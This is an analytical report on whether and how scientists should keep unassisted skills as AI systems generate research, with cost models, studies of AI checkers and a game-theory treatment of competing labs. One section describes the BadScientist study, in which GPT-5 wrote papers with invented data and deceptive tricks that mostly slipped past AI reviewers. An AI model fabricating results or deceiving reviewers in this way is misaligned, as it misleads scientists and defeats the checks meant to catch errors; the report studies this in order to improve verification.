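The results for AI-led teams are out of date because those teams used GPT-4 and GPT-4o. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) tested Claude Code and Codex on 221 tasks, and both reproduced a large share of the findings. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) reports that agents had saturated CORE-Bench, an earlier test of the same ability, by June 2026. Papers outside the established tests can still be difficult. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Automated Computational Reproducibility Checks*, agents reproduced 56% of the target results from 16 papers published in 2025. Their success rate was 30 percentage points higher when they had the original code.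 The project is still classifying the agents' mistakes.

Agents can therefore take over much of the re-running. The 2024 experiment doesn't show whether a person with a current agent would still find fewer major errors than a person alone, so it is well worth repeating.

### Checks of AI-generated research

In *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) report one of the few systematic checks of research written by an AI system. The system, also called Kosmos, takes a data set and a research question, works for up to 12 hours and writes reports in which each statement cites either code or a paper. Its developers at Edison Scientific took 102 statements from three reports and asked scientists to test each one with their own analysis or literature search, without seeing Kosmos's code or sources.

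| Type of statement | Accurate | Number implied by the percentages |
|---|---|---|
| Result of a data analysis | 85.5% | 47 of 55 |
| Claim about the literature | 82.1% | 23 of 28 |
| Interpretation combining the two | 57.9% | 11 of 19 |
| All | 79.4% | 81 of 102 |

Interpretations were the weakest part, but there were only 19, so the true rate could be from about 36% to 77%. The developers also chose the three reports, which they describe as representative. Kosmos is now a year old.

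One of Kosmos's discoveries shows why interpretation needs a separate check. Kosmos analysed chemical measurements from the brains of cooled mice, and its estimates for the main chemicals almost exactly matched those of the scientists who had collected the data. It then used the data to argue that the brain was recycling the building blocks of DNA and RNA rather than making new ones. Mitchener and colleagues point out that the data recorded only how much of each chemical was present at one moment. Measuring how fast the brain was making or recycling them would require tracking the chemicals over time. Re-running the code would have reproduced the analysis without revealing this problem. The check requires a person, or another AI system, that understands what such a measurement can show.

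Another option is to have AI systems review the finished papers. In *BadScientist*, Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5 write machine learning papers without doing any experiments. GPT-5 invented data and used tricks such as exaggerating improvements, choosing flattering comparisons and hiding gaps in proofs. Three other OpenAI models then reviewed the papers. Jiang and colleagues had set the standard for acceptance by running the same reviewers on 200 real conference submissions.

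With some of the tricks, up to 82% of the fabricated papers met that standard. The AI reviewers often noted a problem with a paper's integrity and still gave it a passing score. When Jiang and colleagues told them to look for fabrication, they did barely better than chance. The reviewers were older models that saw only the text and could not run anything. Human reviewers who saw only the text might have been fooled too. A team that asked for the raw data and the experimental code would have been much more likely to catch the fabrication, since there had been no experiments.

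### How many findings to check

A team can rarely check AI-generated work completely, so it has to take a sample. An average Kosmos run involves 42,000 lines of code and 1,500 papers, and Mitchener and colleagues estimate that an expert would need about four months to do the same amount of reading and analysis.

Suppose that a share f of an AI system's findings is false and that a check exposes a share c of the false findings it examines. The chance that n random checks expose at least one is

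P = 1 − (1 − f × c)ⁿ

If 10% of findings are false and a check catches 80% of the false findings it examines, each check has an 8% chance of exposing a false finding. Twenty checks then have about an 81% chance (1 − 0.92²⁰) of exposing at least one.

| Share of findings that are false | Chance that 20 checks expose at least one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81% | 36 |
| 5% | 56% | 74 |
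| 2% | 28% | 186 |

A small team can therefore discover that a system is unreliable, but it can't find most of the system's errors. If the system has produced 1,000 findings and 100 are false, twenty checks will expose one or two and miss the rest. The team can find more if it works out what caused each error and looks for the same mistake in the other findings. An AI agent could help a lot with that search.

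If the team also wrongly rejects 5% of sound findings, twenty checks will produce an average of 0.9 false alarms and 1.6 correct rejections, so more than a third of its rejections will be wrong. A second team should repeat any check that leads to a rejection, which adds little to the total work because rejections are few.

### Why a less accurate checker can still help

A second checker is most useful if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose two checkers each miss 20% of errors. If their misses are independent, both miss the same error 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time. If their misses have a correlation r, the chance that both miss it is

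m² + r × m × (1 − m)

where m is the share that each one misses. With a correlation of 0.5, this comes to 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 12%, three times as many as with independent checkers.

AI models are likely to miss the same errors, since companies train them on similar material in similar ways. For example, Claude, GPT and Gemini all missed the same terms in Schwartz's calculation. Richardson and colleagues cite research showing that debate among similar AI agents adds little to a simple majority vote. In *BadScientist*, Jiang and colleagues proved that averaging several reviewers' scores makes them more reliable if the reviewers' random errors are independent, but averaging did not correct a weakness that all three reviewers in the study shared.

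This is why people can be worth including even if they are less accurate than an AI. For example, an AI checker might miss 10% of errors and a person 30%, and a team already using the AI could add either that person or a second copy of the AI.

| Second checker | Misses alone | Correlation with the first AI | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another copy of the AI | 10% | 0.8 | 8.2% |
| A person | 30% | 0.1 | 4.4% |

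When the checkers differ in accuracy, the formula becomes m₁m₂ + r√[m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂)]. The person is three times as likely as the AI to miss an error, yet adding the person nearly halves the number that get through. With these figures, the second copy of the AI is the better choice if the correlation between the person's misses and the first AI's is above about 0.38.

The correlations in this example are invented. A laboratory could measure the real ones by giving people and several AI models the same planted errors and counting how often they miss the same errors. If models from different companies miss errors nearly independently, a second model will be cheaper than a person and probably better.

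People also lose this advantage if they rely on the AI while checking. Someone who asks it where to look will tend to miss what it misses. Team members should therefore do a first pass and write down their conclusions before they consult the AI.

### How the work preserves skill

A first pass without AI also gives team members practice. They have to understand an unfamiliar analysis, judge whether the design could support the conclusion, and find the cause of anything odd. Unlike most exercises, the work is useful in itself, and the faults are unplanned. The AI's findings and the original scientist's reply provide feedback, although either could be wrong.

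Skill seems to matter in this work. In the Institute's project, teams with more coding experience found fewer results to be robust. The Institute compares this to a detective's trained eye. Experienced teams were less likely to have picked a paper because they doubted it, so a preference for suspicious papers doesn't explain the difference. None of these programmes seems to have tested whether taking part improved participants' skills.

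An institute could ask each scientist to serve on a team for ten days a year, about 5% of working time. This is more than the 2% needed to practise a single skill in the earlier example, but scientists would practise several skills at once. Students could join experienced members, as they already do at the Institute's one-day events. A permanent team would be quicker and more consistent, but only its members would get the practice.

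### Limits of adversarial teams

The main obstacle to testing laboratory findings is time. An AI system can propose a new hypothesis every few minutes, while repeating one animal experiment may take months. Automated laboratories could speed this up, but a faulty instrument or protocol could then affect both the original experiment and the repeat. King warns that AI scientists could "automate error". Teams will probably have to reserve new experiments for findings that others are about to rely on, such as one that would lead to a clinical trial.

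Suitable people can also be hard to find. SCORE could attempt replications only where researchers with the right interests, expertise and equipment were available. It had 1,500 papers to choose from, started work on 198 and finished 164.

As AI-generated research grows, teams will be tempted to use AI for the checking too. That is sensible for re-running code, but a team that only reads the AI's results no longer practises finding errors itself, and it will miss whatever the AI misses.

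Scientists also gain little by doing this work. SCORE's replication paper describes a research culture that rewards new and interesting findings and discourages the correction of errors. Brodeur and colleagues offered participants co-authorship regardless of their team's results, but no money. That attracted 288 people for a day each, but it would be a poor reward for someone who spent a year on such checks. SCORE's replication paper has 292 authors, and a hiring committee can't tell what any one of them did. Separate reports on each finding, signed by the two or three people who checked it, would make it easier to credit each person's work.

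## Whether unassisted skill is worth its cost

Every remedy takes time or money that scientists could spend on new research. Most proposals treat unassisted skill as a safeguard, because someone who can still do the work may catch a mistake before it does harm. On that view, a remedy is worth that time or money only if it helps catch mistakes. But some people think human understanding is worth having even if it never prevents a mistake.

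### What skilled people protect against

In *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce*, DeBardeleben (2026), of Los Alamos National Laboratory, supposes that AI becomes better, faster and cheaper than people at nearly all scientific work done on a computer. This assumption makes preserving human competence harder to defend, because the defense can't rest on the unreliability of today's tools. DeBardeleben argues that science would still be short of well-chosen questions, access to the physical world, well-supported conclusions and institutions that can answer for their decisions.

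Conclusions would remain a problem partly because AI models tend to make the same errors. DeBardeleben adds that a whole research programme can rest on one mistaken assumption even when every project in it looks plausible. Scientists who learned the subject from their own experiments have separate grounds for doubting that assumption.

Skilled people also help a laboratory recover when it loses a tool. A developer can change a model, withdraw it or raise its price. The accountants who had relied on automation for a decade discovered what they had forgotten only after they lost the system. A laboratory could probably guard against this by keeping a few skilled people who can teach the rest.

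Someone also has to choose what to study. In DeBardeleben's example, AI agents propose 10,000 materials that might survive an extreme environment, and simulations cut the list to forty. The programme chooses six to make, but only two fit the instrument schedule. Its leader may then have to choose between the material scientists would learn the most from and the one an urgent project needs. This choice depends on priorities, and a leader could make it without being able to write the simulation. Unassisted skill matters more for noticing when the simulation is wrong for these materials, making the forty candidates a poor selection.

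Finally, society needs people who can hold AI developers to account. The companies that build AI systems also produce much of the evidence about how well those systems work. If nobody outside a company can judge a diagnosis or an analysis without using its products, regulators and customers have to trust the company's claims. Shah's *In Defense of (Human-led) Science* argues that people can take responsibility for scientific work only if they understand it.

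DeBardeleben also raises a serious objection to the premise. If agents reason so well, they should also make it easier to choose questions and check conclusions. The remaining limits are things reasoning can't supply, such as a measurement nobody has made or the authority to accept a risk. Neither necessarily requires a scientist who can work without AI.

### Hard diagnoses

Unaided people are already much weaker than AI at some tasks. In October 2026 *Science* published a Microsoft study of MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system. The test used 304 complex cases from The New England Journal of Medicine and 325 emergency department records, according to ICT&health's *AI outperforms doctors in simulated medical diagnosis* (2026). The AI and the doctors started with limited information and had to ask questions and order tests.

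MAI-DxO diagnosed 83% of the complex cases correctly, compared with 36% for generalist doctors who had reference materials. Without references, the doctors scored 22%, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). On the emergency cases, the AI scored 80% and the doctors scored 47%. The Express Tribune's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) reports that the AI's investigations also cost less.

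The comparison left out the specialist teams to whom a generalist would normally refer such patients. The cases were simulations in which one AI system supplied the patient's details and another scored the diagnoses. Still, a gap of 47 percentage points is too large to dismiss, and it makes checking the AI's diagnoses difficult for doctors.

Suppose that a doctor and the AI make independent mistakes on the complex cases. In 100 cases, only the AI would be right in about 53 and only the doctor in about 6. A doctor who overruled the AI at every disagreement would therefore lose about 53 correct diagnoses and gain about 6. To improve on the AI's results, the doctor would have to recognise those six cases, perhaps by noticing a symptom that the AI's diagnosis leaves unexplained. The study measured how well doctors diagnose, which is a different skill from recognising when the AI is wrong.

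AI can do some of this checking itself. DoNews's *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026) explains that MAI-DxO has one model play five doctors, including one who looks for evidence against the favoured diagnosis. In one case, a patient had weak legs, bruises, bleeding gums and lost teeth. GPT-5 alone focused on nerve problems. MAI-DxO took into account the patient's gastric bypass and low fruit intake, ordered a vitamin C test and diagnosed scurvy. The researchers chose this example, but it suggests that giving copies of a model different roles can remove some errors they would otherwise share.

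Practice without AI also takes time from discovery, and each hour of it displaces more research as the tools improve. DeBardeleben cites OpenAI's figures for August 2026, when the company's research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every human working day. A day spent working by hand could leave much of that capacity idle.

In laboratory sciences the loss may be smaller. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) argues that as ideas become almost free, the backlog will move to physical testing, which remains expensive. If a group already has a year's worth of untested ideas, two days of practice will hardly delay its discoveries. Mathematicians and programmers would lose more, because their work rarely has to wait for an experiment.

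### What experts added to a computer-checked proof

In mathematics, AI now does work that human experts had failed to do for decades. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) describes two results from a few weeks in November: a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, and the solution to a central question about multiplying large tables of numbers. The number of steps needed to multiply two n × n tables grows roughly as n to some power, and OpenAI proved that the power is exactly 9/4. Aaronson had often heard colleagues say they were extremely confident it was 2, so reviewers who relied on intuition would have doubted a correct result.

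Computers can also check proofs more reliably than people. In 2019 two mathematicians posted a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum computers. Aaronson recounts in *The Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture (2008-2019)* that they withdrew it after a colleague found what looked like a fatal flaw in one step. A proof assistant would not have accepted that step.

In November 2026 the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced a proof that had passed such a check. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) reports that the company's research system found the proof using an Anthropic model that is not public. The result means that a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions about random data with exponentially fewer look-ups than an ordinary computer.

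Human experts then worked through the proof and understood it. *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* (Blanc, Docter and colleagues, 2026) organises the argument into four main steps and relates each to earlier mathematics. It proves a weaker numerical bound than the original to make the main ideas clearer. The four experts had already proved a special case themselves, according to InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект за три дні довів математичну гіпотезу* (2026). They used Anthropic's public models while working on the exposition, so the paper is evidence of human understanding but not of unassisted skill.

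Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, believes the proof because the proof assistant Lean has certified it and because experts have understood it, though he had not yet understood it himself. The experts probably added little to Lean's check of correctness. The certificate shows that the conclusion follows from the formal statement, but someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the conjecture.

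People also have to explain what the theorem means. Soon after the announcement, a computer scientist told 137,000 followers that the dream of quantum supremacy was dead. Aaronson pointed out that the theorem rules out only one kind of quantum speed-up, which he and his co-author had already conjectured did not exist. It doesn't affect the quantum method for factoring large numbers, for example. Correcting this mistake required knowledge of the field, but not the ability to find the proof.

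Understanding a proof can be far easier than finding it. In *Sensitivity Conjecture resolved*, Aaronson estimates that a human proof from 2019 was hundreds of thousands or millions of times harder to find than to grasp completely. Mathematicians could therefore keep the ability to understand proofs even if they can't compete with AI at finding them. Students may still need to prove many smaller theorems to gain that ability.

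### Calculators and tools that choose the method

People who doubt that unassisted skills are worth preserving often point to calculators. In the 1970s, critics warned that calculators would make pupils worse at arithmetic, but society adapted, and scientists could spend more time on other work. Engineers once used slide rules and navigators used printed tables, and few people now think society suffers because those skills are rare.

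Work Shift reports that, in research on calculators in schools, pupils with sustained access generally used a wider range of problem-solving approaches, but mental arithmetic declined significantly when schools introduced calculators before pupils had learned the basics. The article names no individual studies, so its summary is only a rough guide. If it is right, the findings support teaching a skill before automating it, and give no reason to skip teaching it.

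AI also differs from a calculator because, as Krishnan points out, it can choose the method as well as carry it out. Suppose that 100 patients start taking a drug, 20 drop out and 60 of the other 80 improve. Dividing 60 by 80 gives a success rate of 75%, and dividing 60 by 100 gives 60%. A calculator does either division correctly. An AI tool asked whether the drug works has to decide how to count the patients who dropped out, and a user who doesn't know that this is a choice will not question it.

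The distinction between carrying out a method and choosing one doesn't settle whether unassisted skill is worth keeping, because people often let others choose methods for them. A biologist may rely on a statistician and never learn much statistics. This works when the statistician is reliable and someone else can judge the work. Calculators need almost no checking because they very rarely make arithmetic errors. If AI tools became that reliable at choosing methods, much of the case for unassisted skill as a safeguard would disappear. Until then, comparing AI tools to calculators makes more sense for carrying out a statistical test than for choosing one.

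### A break-even rule

A simple calculation, offered as an illustration, shows what a safeguard might be worth. Preservation pays if

p × L × d > C

where p is the yearly chance of a serious error that would otherwise go undetected, L is the loss it would cause, d is the added chance of catching it because people have kept their skills, and C is the yearly cost of preservation.

With p = 2%, L = $500 million and d = 0.3, preservation is worth up to $3 million a year. A $500 million loss is plausible in medicine. Tomašev and colleagues cite an estimate that bringing a new drug to market costs $2.6 billion, so a false result that led a company into large trials could waste hundreds of millions of dollars.

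The value of preservation depends heavily on d, the amount that skilled people add to the chance of catching the error. If d is only 3 percentage points, preservation is worth $300,000 a year. At 0.3 points it is worth $30,000, and at zero it is worth nothing as a safeguard, however large the loss. A very large loss can offset a small d, but then a slight mistake in estimating d changes the result by millions of dollars.

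The value of d can approach zero for different reasons. A proof assistant may leave nothing for people to find in the steps of a proof, or AI checkers may catch everything that people would. In those cases an institution can reasonably drop the safeguard. But d can also be low because reviewers are overloaded. DeBardeleben cites a warning that a fast stream of agent actions can reduce human review to routine approval. More practice won't help reviewers who have no time to use their skills, so the institution should give them fewer and more important decisions.

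A laboratory could estimate d by planting errors in analyses, keeping the ones its AI checkers miss, and giving them to two groups of scientists. If people who have kept up their skills catch 12 of 40 errors and people who haven't catch 2 of 40, d is about 0.25. With samples this small, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.09 to 0.41, so preserving skills could be worth between $0.9 million and $4.1 million a year.

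False alarms reduce the benefit. If skilled reviewers wrongly stop ten sound projects a year and each delay costs $100,000, preservation is worth $2 million instead of $3 million. The matrix result and the diagnosis study both suggest that experts who trust their own judgement over an AI's will sometimes be wrong.

Uncertainty about future AI is a reason to keep at least some unassisted skill. If there is a 10% chance that d will be 0.3 and a 90% chance that it will be zero, its expected value is 0.03, which still justifies spending $300,000 a year. If experts take ten years to train, an institution that waits to find out the value of d may be too late to replace the experts it has lost.

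### What the remedies cost

The table applies the earlier examples to an imaginary institute with 200 scientists, each costing $250,000 a year, and 20 new doctoral students a year, each costing $80,000. A working year has 220 eight-hour days. The two days for simulation training are a guess. The last column divides each cost by p × L, which is $10 million, to show how much a remedy must raise the chance of catching a serious error to cover its cost.

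| Remedy | Who takes part | Cost per year | d needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required unassisted practice | All 200 scientists, one skill, 2% of working time | $1.0 million | 0.10 |
| Simulation training | All 200, two days each, plus 20 days to prepare cases | $0.5 million | 0.05 |
| Hands-on curricula | 20 students, 37.5 extra days and 35 hours of supervision each | $0.4 million | 0.04 |
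| AI assistants that teach | 20 students, 33 hours each | $30,000, plus building the tool | 0.003 |
| Competence checks | Ten people who sign off important results, 17 hours each | $24,000, plus writing the tests | 0.002 |
| Reserve pool | 20 experts and 8 trainees, full time | $7.0 million | 0.70 |
| Adversarial validation teams | All 200, ten days each | $2.3 million | 0.23 |

Competence checks look like good value, but they catch errors only if people who fail get more training or someone else checks their work. Practice may cost twice what the table suggests, because the decay rate for accuracy implies spending 4% of working time on each skill. The reserve pool is far too expensive for one institute, but if ten similar institutes shared it, each would pay $0.7 million and need a d of only 0.07.

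Adversarial teams look for errors directly, but each paper takes 39 working days, so their 2,000 days cover about 51 papers. If the institute produces 500 papers a year and the teams choose at random, even perfect checks would catch only about a tenth of serious errors, well short of the 23% needed to break even. The teams can justify their time only by concentrating on results where errors could do the most damage.

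An institute can't simply add up the benefits of several remedies, since two of them may catch the same error. It could reasonably start by training students and testing the ten people who sign off results, then measure how many errors still get through. A yearly calculation leaves out some of the benefits of training students, because the skills may last for much of a career.

### Understanding for its own sake

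These calculations wouldn't satisfy someone who values human understanding in itself. Shah argues that science is valuable partly because it changes the people who do it. In Shah's view, a world with "papers but not understanding, discoveries but not discoverers" would be poorer even if every paper were correct. Since this argument doesn't depend on errors in the papers, building better AI checkers does not address it.

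Human understanding has to compete with other things people value. A patient waiting for a treatment may not care whether any human understands how it was discovered. The argument for preserving unassisted skill is more persuasive in pure mathematics or cosmology, where understanding is much of what people want from research. It doesn't require every scientist to practise working unassisted or every skill to survive, as long as enough people can follow the important results and explain them to others.

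Understanding may not require working without AI, either. The Transmitter's columnist considers the idea that writing helps scientists think because it forces them to put vague ideas into a form they can inspect. If so, talking with a colleague, or perhaps with an AI system, might do the same. The columnist would still protect first papers, first grants and qualifying exams from AI use, because being wrong does the most harm early in a career.

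Paying experts to understand AI's results may be affordable. According to DeBardeleben, OpenAI's October 2026 mathematics release contained 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. If each group took four experts two weeks, which is a rough guess, the work would take about 68 person-years and cost about $17 million. Aaronson wonders when people will have time to digest all the new solutions. There are enough mathematicians to absorb the October release, but they would have to give up some of their own research, and more results arrive every month.

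## Whether competing institutions would keep the rules

A laboratory may agree that unassisted skill is worth the time it takes to maintain and still cancel its practice sessions because a rival has cancelled its own. The two laboratories compete for the same grants, staff and journal space.

### Two laboratories

Suppose two laboratories work on similar problems, and each has to decide whether to keep up regular practice without AI. The table gives each laboratory an invented score for the year that combines its results, its grants and the reliability of its work.

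| | B keeps practising | B skips practice |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps practising | A gets 5, B gets 5 | A gets 3, B gets 6 |
| A skips practice | A gets 6, B gets 3 | A gets 4, B gets 4 |

If only one laboratory skips the rules, it produces more and wins grants that would have gone to its rival, while the rival's skilled staff continue to catch errors that would mislead both. If both skip the rules, neither gains an advantage and more errors go uncaught.

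Each institution does better by skipping practice, whatever its rival does. If B practises, A gets 6 by skipping and 5 by practising. If B skips, A gets 4 by skipping and 3 by practising. B faces the same choice, so both skip and get 4 each, although each would have got 5 if both had practised. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Skipping never gains a laboratory more than 1, so an expected penalty above 1 makes practice the better choice. If F is the penalty and q is the chance that someone catches a violation, the condition is

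q × F > 1

If inspectors catch a quarter of violations, the penalty must exceed 4, which is most of what a laboratory earns in a good year. A payment of more than 1 to laboratories that practise would work equally well.

The two laboratories might also cooperate without any penalty if they expect to compete for years. Suppose each practises until the other skips practice, and then skips for good. Skipping first gains a laboratory 1 in the first year and loses it 1 in every later year, so it benefits only if it values each year's results less than half as much as the previous year's. But each laboratory has to see whether the other is practising, and a group can drop its practice sessions without outsiders noticing. The later losses also matter less to a postdoc on a two-year contract, who may leave before most of them occur.

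The example exaggerates the temptation to skip a modest rule. Going from 5 to 6 is a gain of 20%, while practising one skill takes about 2% of working time by the earlier estimate. Rules that keep doctoral students away from AI for months come closer to the example, since the sample first year took an extra 17% of a student's time.

### How much scientists gain from using AI

*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) analysed 41.3 million papers published in six natural sciences since 1980. Scientists who used AI methods published about three times as many papers a year as those who didn't, received nearly five times as many citations, and began leading projects 1.37 years sooner. But the AI papers as a group covered a 4.63% narrower range of topics than the others. As in the two-laboratory example, individual scientists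 seem to gain from a practice that may leave their field worse off.

AI teams also had 31% fewer junior scientists, an average of 1.99 compared with 2.89. If AI is the reason, fewer newcomers get the chance to learn by working on a project.

These are correlations, and some of the gap may come from how Hao and colleagues classified scientists. When they traced careers, they counted anyone who had published an AI paper as an AI scientist. Only 0.75% of the papers used AI. If those papers were distributed at random, a scientist with 30 papers would have a 20% chance of having written at least one, while a scientist with five would have less than a 4% chance. AI scientists would then look more productive even if AI had not helped them. The advantage remained when Hao and colleagues compared people with similar early careers, but they concede that they can't fully establish the cause. Most of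 their data also predate chatbots.

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues come closer to isolating the effect in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (*Science*, 2025). They searched the abstracts of 2.1 million preprints posted up to June 2024 for vocabulary typical of language models. They compared each adopter's output before and after the first sign of AI use with that of similar scientists who showed no sign of it. Adopters' output rose 36.2% on arXiv, which covers mainly physics, mathematics and computing, 52.9% on the biology site bioRxiv, and 59.8% on the social science site SSRN.

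Comparing people with their own past controls for lasting differences in talent or resources. But a scientist can show signs of AI use only by posting a paper, so a productive spell that would have happened anyway could look like an effect of AI. Kusumegi and colleagues don't claim to have identified a cause. The models they studied mainly helped with writing, and today's agents could raise output much more.

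The narrowing of topics is less certain. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined the full text of 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025. Topics in physics and mathematics were as varied after 2022 as before. Computer science had been narrowing since well before then, and an apparent narrowing in biomedicine came largely from standard passages about licensing and authors' contributions. These findings don't contradict Hao and colleagues, because AI papers were such a small share of their total that they could be narrower without changing the average. But they suggest that language models have not yet drawn whole fields towards the same few topics.

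Competition may encourage AI use. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) estimates that papers in crowded research areas contain more AI-modified text, as do papers by people who often post preprints. But crowded areas may simply attract people who like new tools.

All of these studies measure the advantage of using AI, not the advantage of skipping practice. A scientist who uses AI for 98% of the working year and practises without it for the other 2% can keep nearly all of the extra output. The figures therefore suggest that institutions are least likely to keep rules that ban AI from whole tasks, such as writing first drafts.

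### What young mathematicians say

*Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) reports a survey of 268 graduate students and postdocs from nearly 60 institutions, conducted in September and early October. In the survey, 69.9% said they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics over the previous couple of months. *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will* (Romero, 2026) gives further figures, read off the survey's charts. According to these, 9% had become more likely to stay. Some 76% expected AI to make it harder to get a tenure-track job, and 7% expected the opposite. Among those who used AI for research, 55% disliked doing so and 31% liked it.

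The survey, which its organisers call an informal temperature check, spread through department email lists and word of mouth, so people with strong feelings about AI may have been more likely to answer. The question about staying in mathematics didn't mention AI, and other things were also driving young people away. Powell (2026), in *Survey of young researchers raises concerns over future of science in U.S*, reports that fewer young researchers are planning academic careers as policies on funding and international students change.

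The written comments are more useful here than the percentages, because a few come from people who face the two-laboratory problem themselves. One mathematician would prefer never to use AI but feels pressure to keep up with people who do, and would "strictly abide by the norms" if the whole field agreed on some. A doctoral student avoids AI in order to learn, watches other students publish more, and doubts that people are honest about how much AI they use. Another student's adviser expects heavy use, which leaves less room for learning things slowly. These are only a few comments, but they suggest that some people who use AI heavily would accept a rule if it also bound their rivals.

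### Where the pressure comes from

In medical research, competition for funding is growing for reasons that have little to do with AI. *Tracking Two Years of Change in NIH Funding* (2026), from the Association of American Medical Colleges, shows that the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, made fewer awards in 2025 and fewer again in 2026. *Academy Update* (2026), a briefing for imaging researchers, puts the fall at nearly 12% since the year before President Trump took office. Worse odds give scientists more reason to spend a day on extra applications rather than on working without AI.

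AI may also improve a grant application's chances. Granted AI's *The AI Grant Writing Paradox* reports that AI-assisted proposals to NIH are funded more often and are less innovative. However, this is a blog post from a company with a commercial interest in such proposals.

Publishing rewards volume, and careless work often goes unpunished. Salatino and colleagues report that more than 50 papers accepted by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, contained fake AI-generated references, and that the authors faced no tangible consequences. Reviewers are under pressure too, and Salatino and colleagues cite an analysis suggesting that AI may have written 21% of the reviews at another major conference, ICLR.

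Hiring committees pass this pressure on to young scientists when they count papers. One respondent to the mathematicians' survey fears that getting a job will require dozens of papers "cranked out by people that don't fully understand them". A committee that read only a candidate's best three papers would weaken the incentive. In the two-laboratory example, halving the value of extra output would cut the gain from skipping to about 0.5. A penalty above 2 would then deter skipping even if inspectors caught only a quarter of violations.

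Companies bear more of the losses from their own mistakes than universities do. A drug company that could lose $500 million on a false result has a good reason to employ people who might catch it, whatever its rivals do. A start-up that needs a result within a year to raise more money may close before a mistake causes it any loss. Commercial research also puts pressure on academics, since AI companies now solve problems that mathematicians have spent years on. The risk that AI would finish first has deterred one survey respondent from at least two projects.

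Competition between countries is the hardest to control, because no authority can fine them all. Kusumegi and colleagues found the largest gains in output, of 43% to 89%, among scholars with Asian names, compared with 24% to 46% for scholars with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries. A government whose scientists write in a second language would give up a lot by restricting AI writing. It would lose far less from a practice rule that took 2% of working time. Some requirements can also apply across borders without a treaty, since an international journal can set them for every author, and a drug regulator can set them for every company that wants to sell in its market.

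### What happened to the NIH rules

No funder seems to require scientists to practise without AI, but NIH has tried to control how they use it. In a policy notice, the agency reported that AI tools had enabled some investigators to submit more than 40 applications in a single round (NIH, 2025). Since September 2025 it has accepted at most six a year from each investigator. It also will not consider applications that AI has substantially developed. If NIH detects AI after making an award, it can suspend or end the grant and refer the case for a misconduct investigation.

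NIH can easily enforce its limit on applications because it only has to count them. Wake Forest CTSI's *Research Administration Network Update* (2026) implies that NIH withdraws applications above the limit. The rule on AI-written text relies on detection software and scientists' honesty. UCSF's *NOT-OD-25-132 AI and Submission Limits Guidance for NIH Applications*, for example, requires investigators to certify that AI did not substantially develop their application. NIH does not appear to have published how many people have broken either rule.

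The limit has not stopped the rise in applications. NIH's *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* (2026) reports a record 33,640 applications for one round of decisions in May 2026 and more than 35,000 already under review for January 2027. NIH doesn't explain the rise, but the limit could not have done much to prevent it, because only 1.3% of applicants in 2024 had submitted more than six, according to NIH's *Apply Responsibly* (2025). If 1,000 applicants send 2,000 applications and 13 of them have to cut back from ten each to six, the total falls by only 52, or 2.6%, and everyone else can still send more than before, up to six each.

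A practice rule should therefore require something a funder can count, such as two supervised sessions a year. A rule that scientists must think before consulting an AI would be as hard to enforce as the ban on AI-written applications. Funders may also have little time for inspections. NIH's panels are so overloaded that most now discuss only 30–35% of applications, down from about half.

### Ways to hold a rule in place

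The table compares five ways to enforce a rule on unassisted skill. Apart from the NIH rules, there is little direct experience to draw on.

| Method | What it could require | How a breach would come to light | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funders' conditions | Supervised practice sessions on set dates | Audits of a sample of grants | Covers only groups that want the money |
| Accreditation | An AI-free test for anyone who signs off important results | People fail the test or don't take it | Most research groups don't need accreditation |
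| Journal requirements | A live explanation of the analysis by one of its authors | The author can't answer questions | Authors can go to another journal |
| Liability | Compensation for harm that a careless error causes | Someone traces the harm back to the error | Comes late, and only if the victim can prove the cause |
| Paying for practice time | Attendance at supervised sessions | Attendance records | Ends when the money does |

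Liability would probably do little to protect skill. If people trace one violation in twenty back to the laboratory responsible, the penalty has to exceed 20 to deter violations, which is four times what a laboratory earns in a good year. Most laboratories would close before they could pay it. Liability suits companies with large reserves and products that cause recognisable harm, such as medicines.

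Journals are better placed to enforce such rules because they deal with authors before publication. One of the surveyed mathematicians suggests that journals reject any paper whose author can't supply a video lecture explaining it. An AI could write the script, so live questions would be a better test. Leading journals would have to adopt the requirement together, or authors in a hurry would submit to one without it.

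Paying for practice removes the conflict between the rule and the group's interests. For ten scientists who cost $250,000 a year each, 2% of working time costs $50,000 a year. A funder could add this to a grant and pay it only after the sessions take place. NIH has taken a small step in this direction. *NIH Awards Record 1,648 Early-Career Investigator Grants, Launches Generation Discovery* (2026) describes plans for R3PEATS, a programme that will support research, infrastructure and training to make results more reproducible. According to the same announcement, NIH made 25% more early-career awards than its ten-year average while its total number of awards fell, which shows that a funder can protect a group it prioritises even when money is short.

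### Whether competition could favour skill

The two-laboratory example assumes that practice gives a laboratory no advantage over its rival. If AI makes papers easy to produce, employers may come to value people who can spot the wrong ones. A laboratory known for reliable results might then win better contracts and staff, and if those gains were worth more than 1, it would practise even without a rule.

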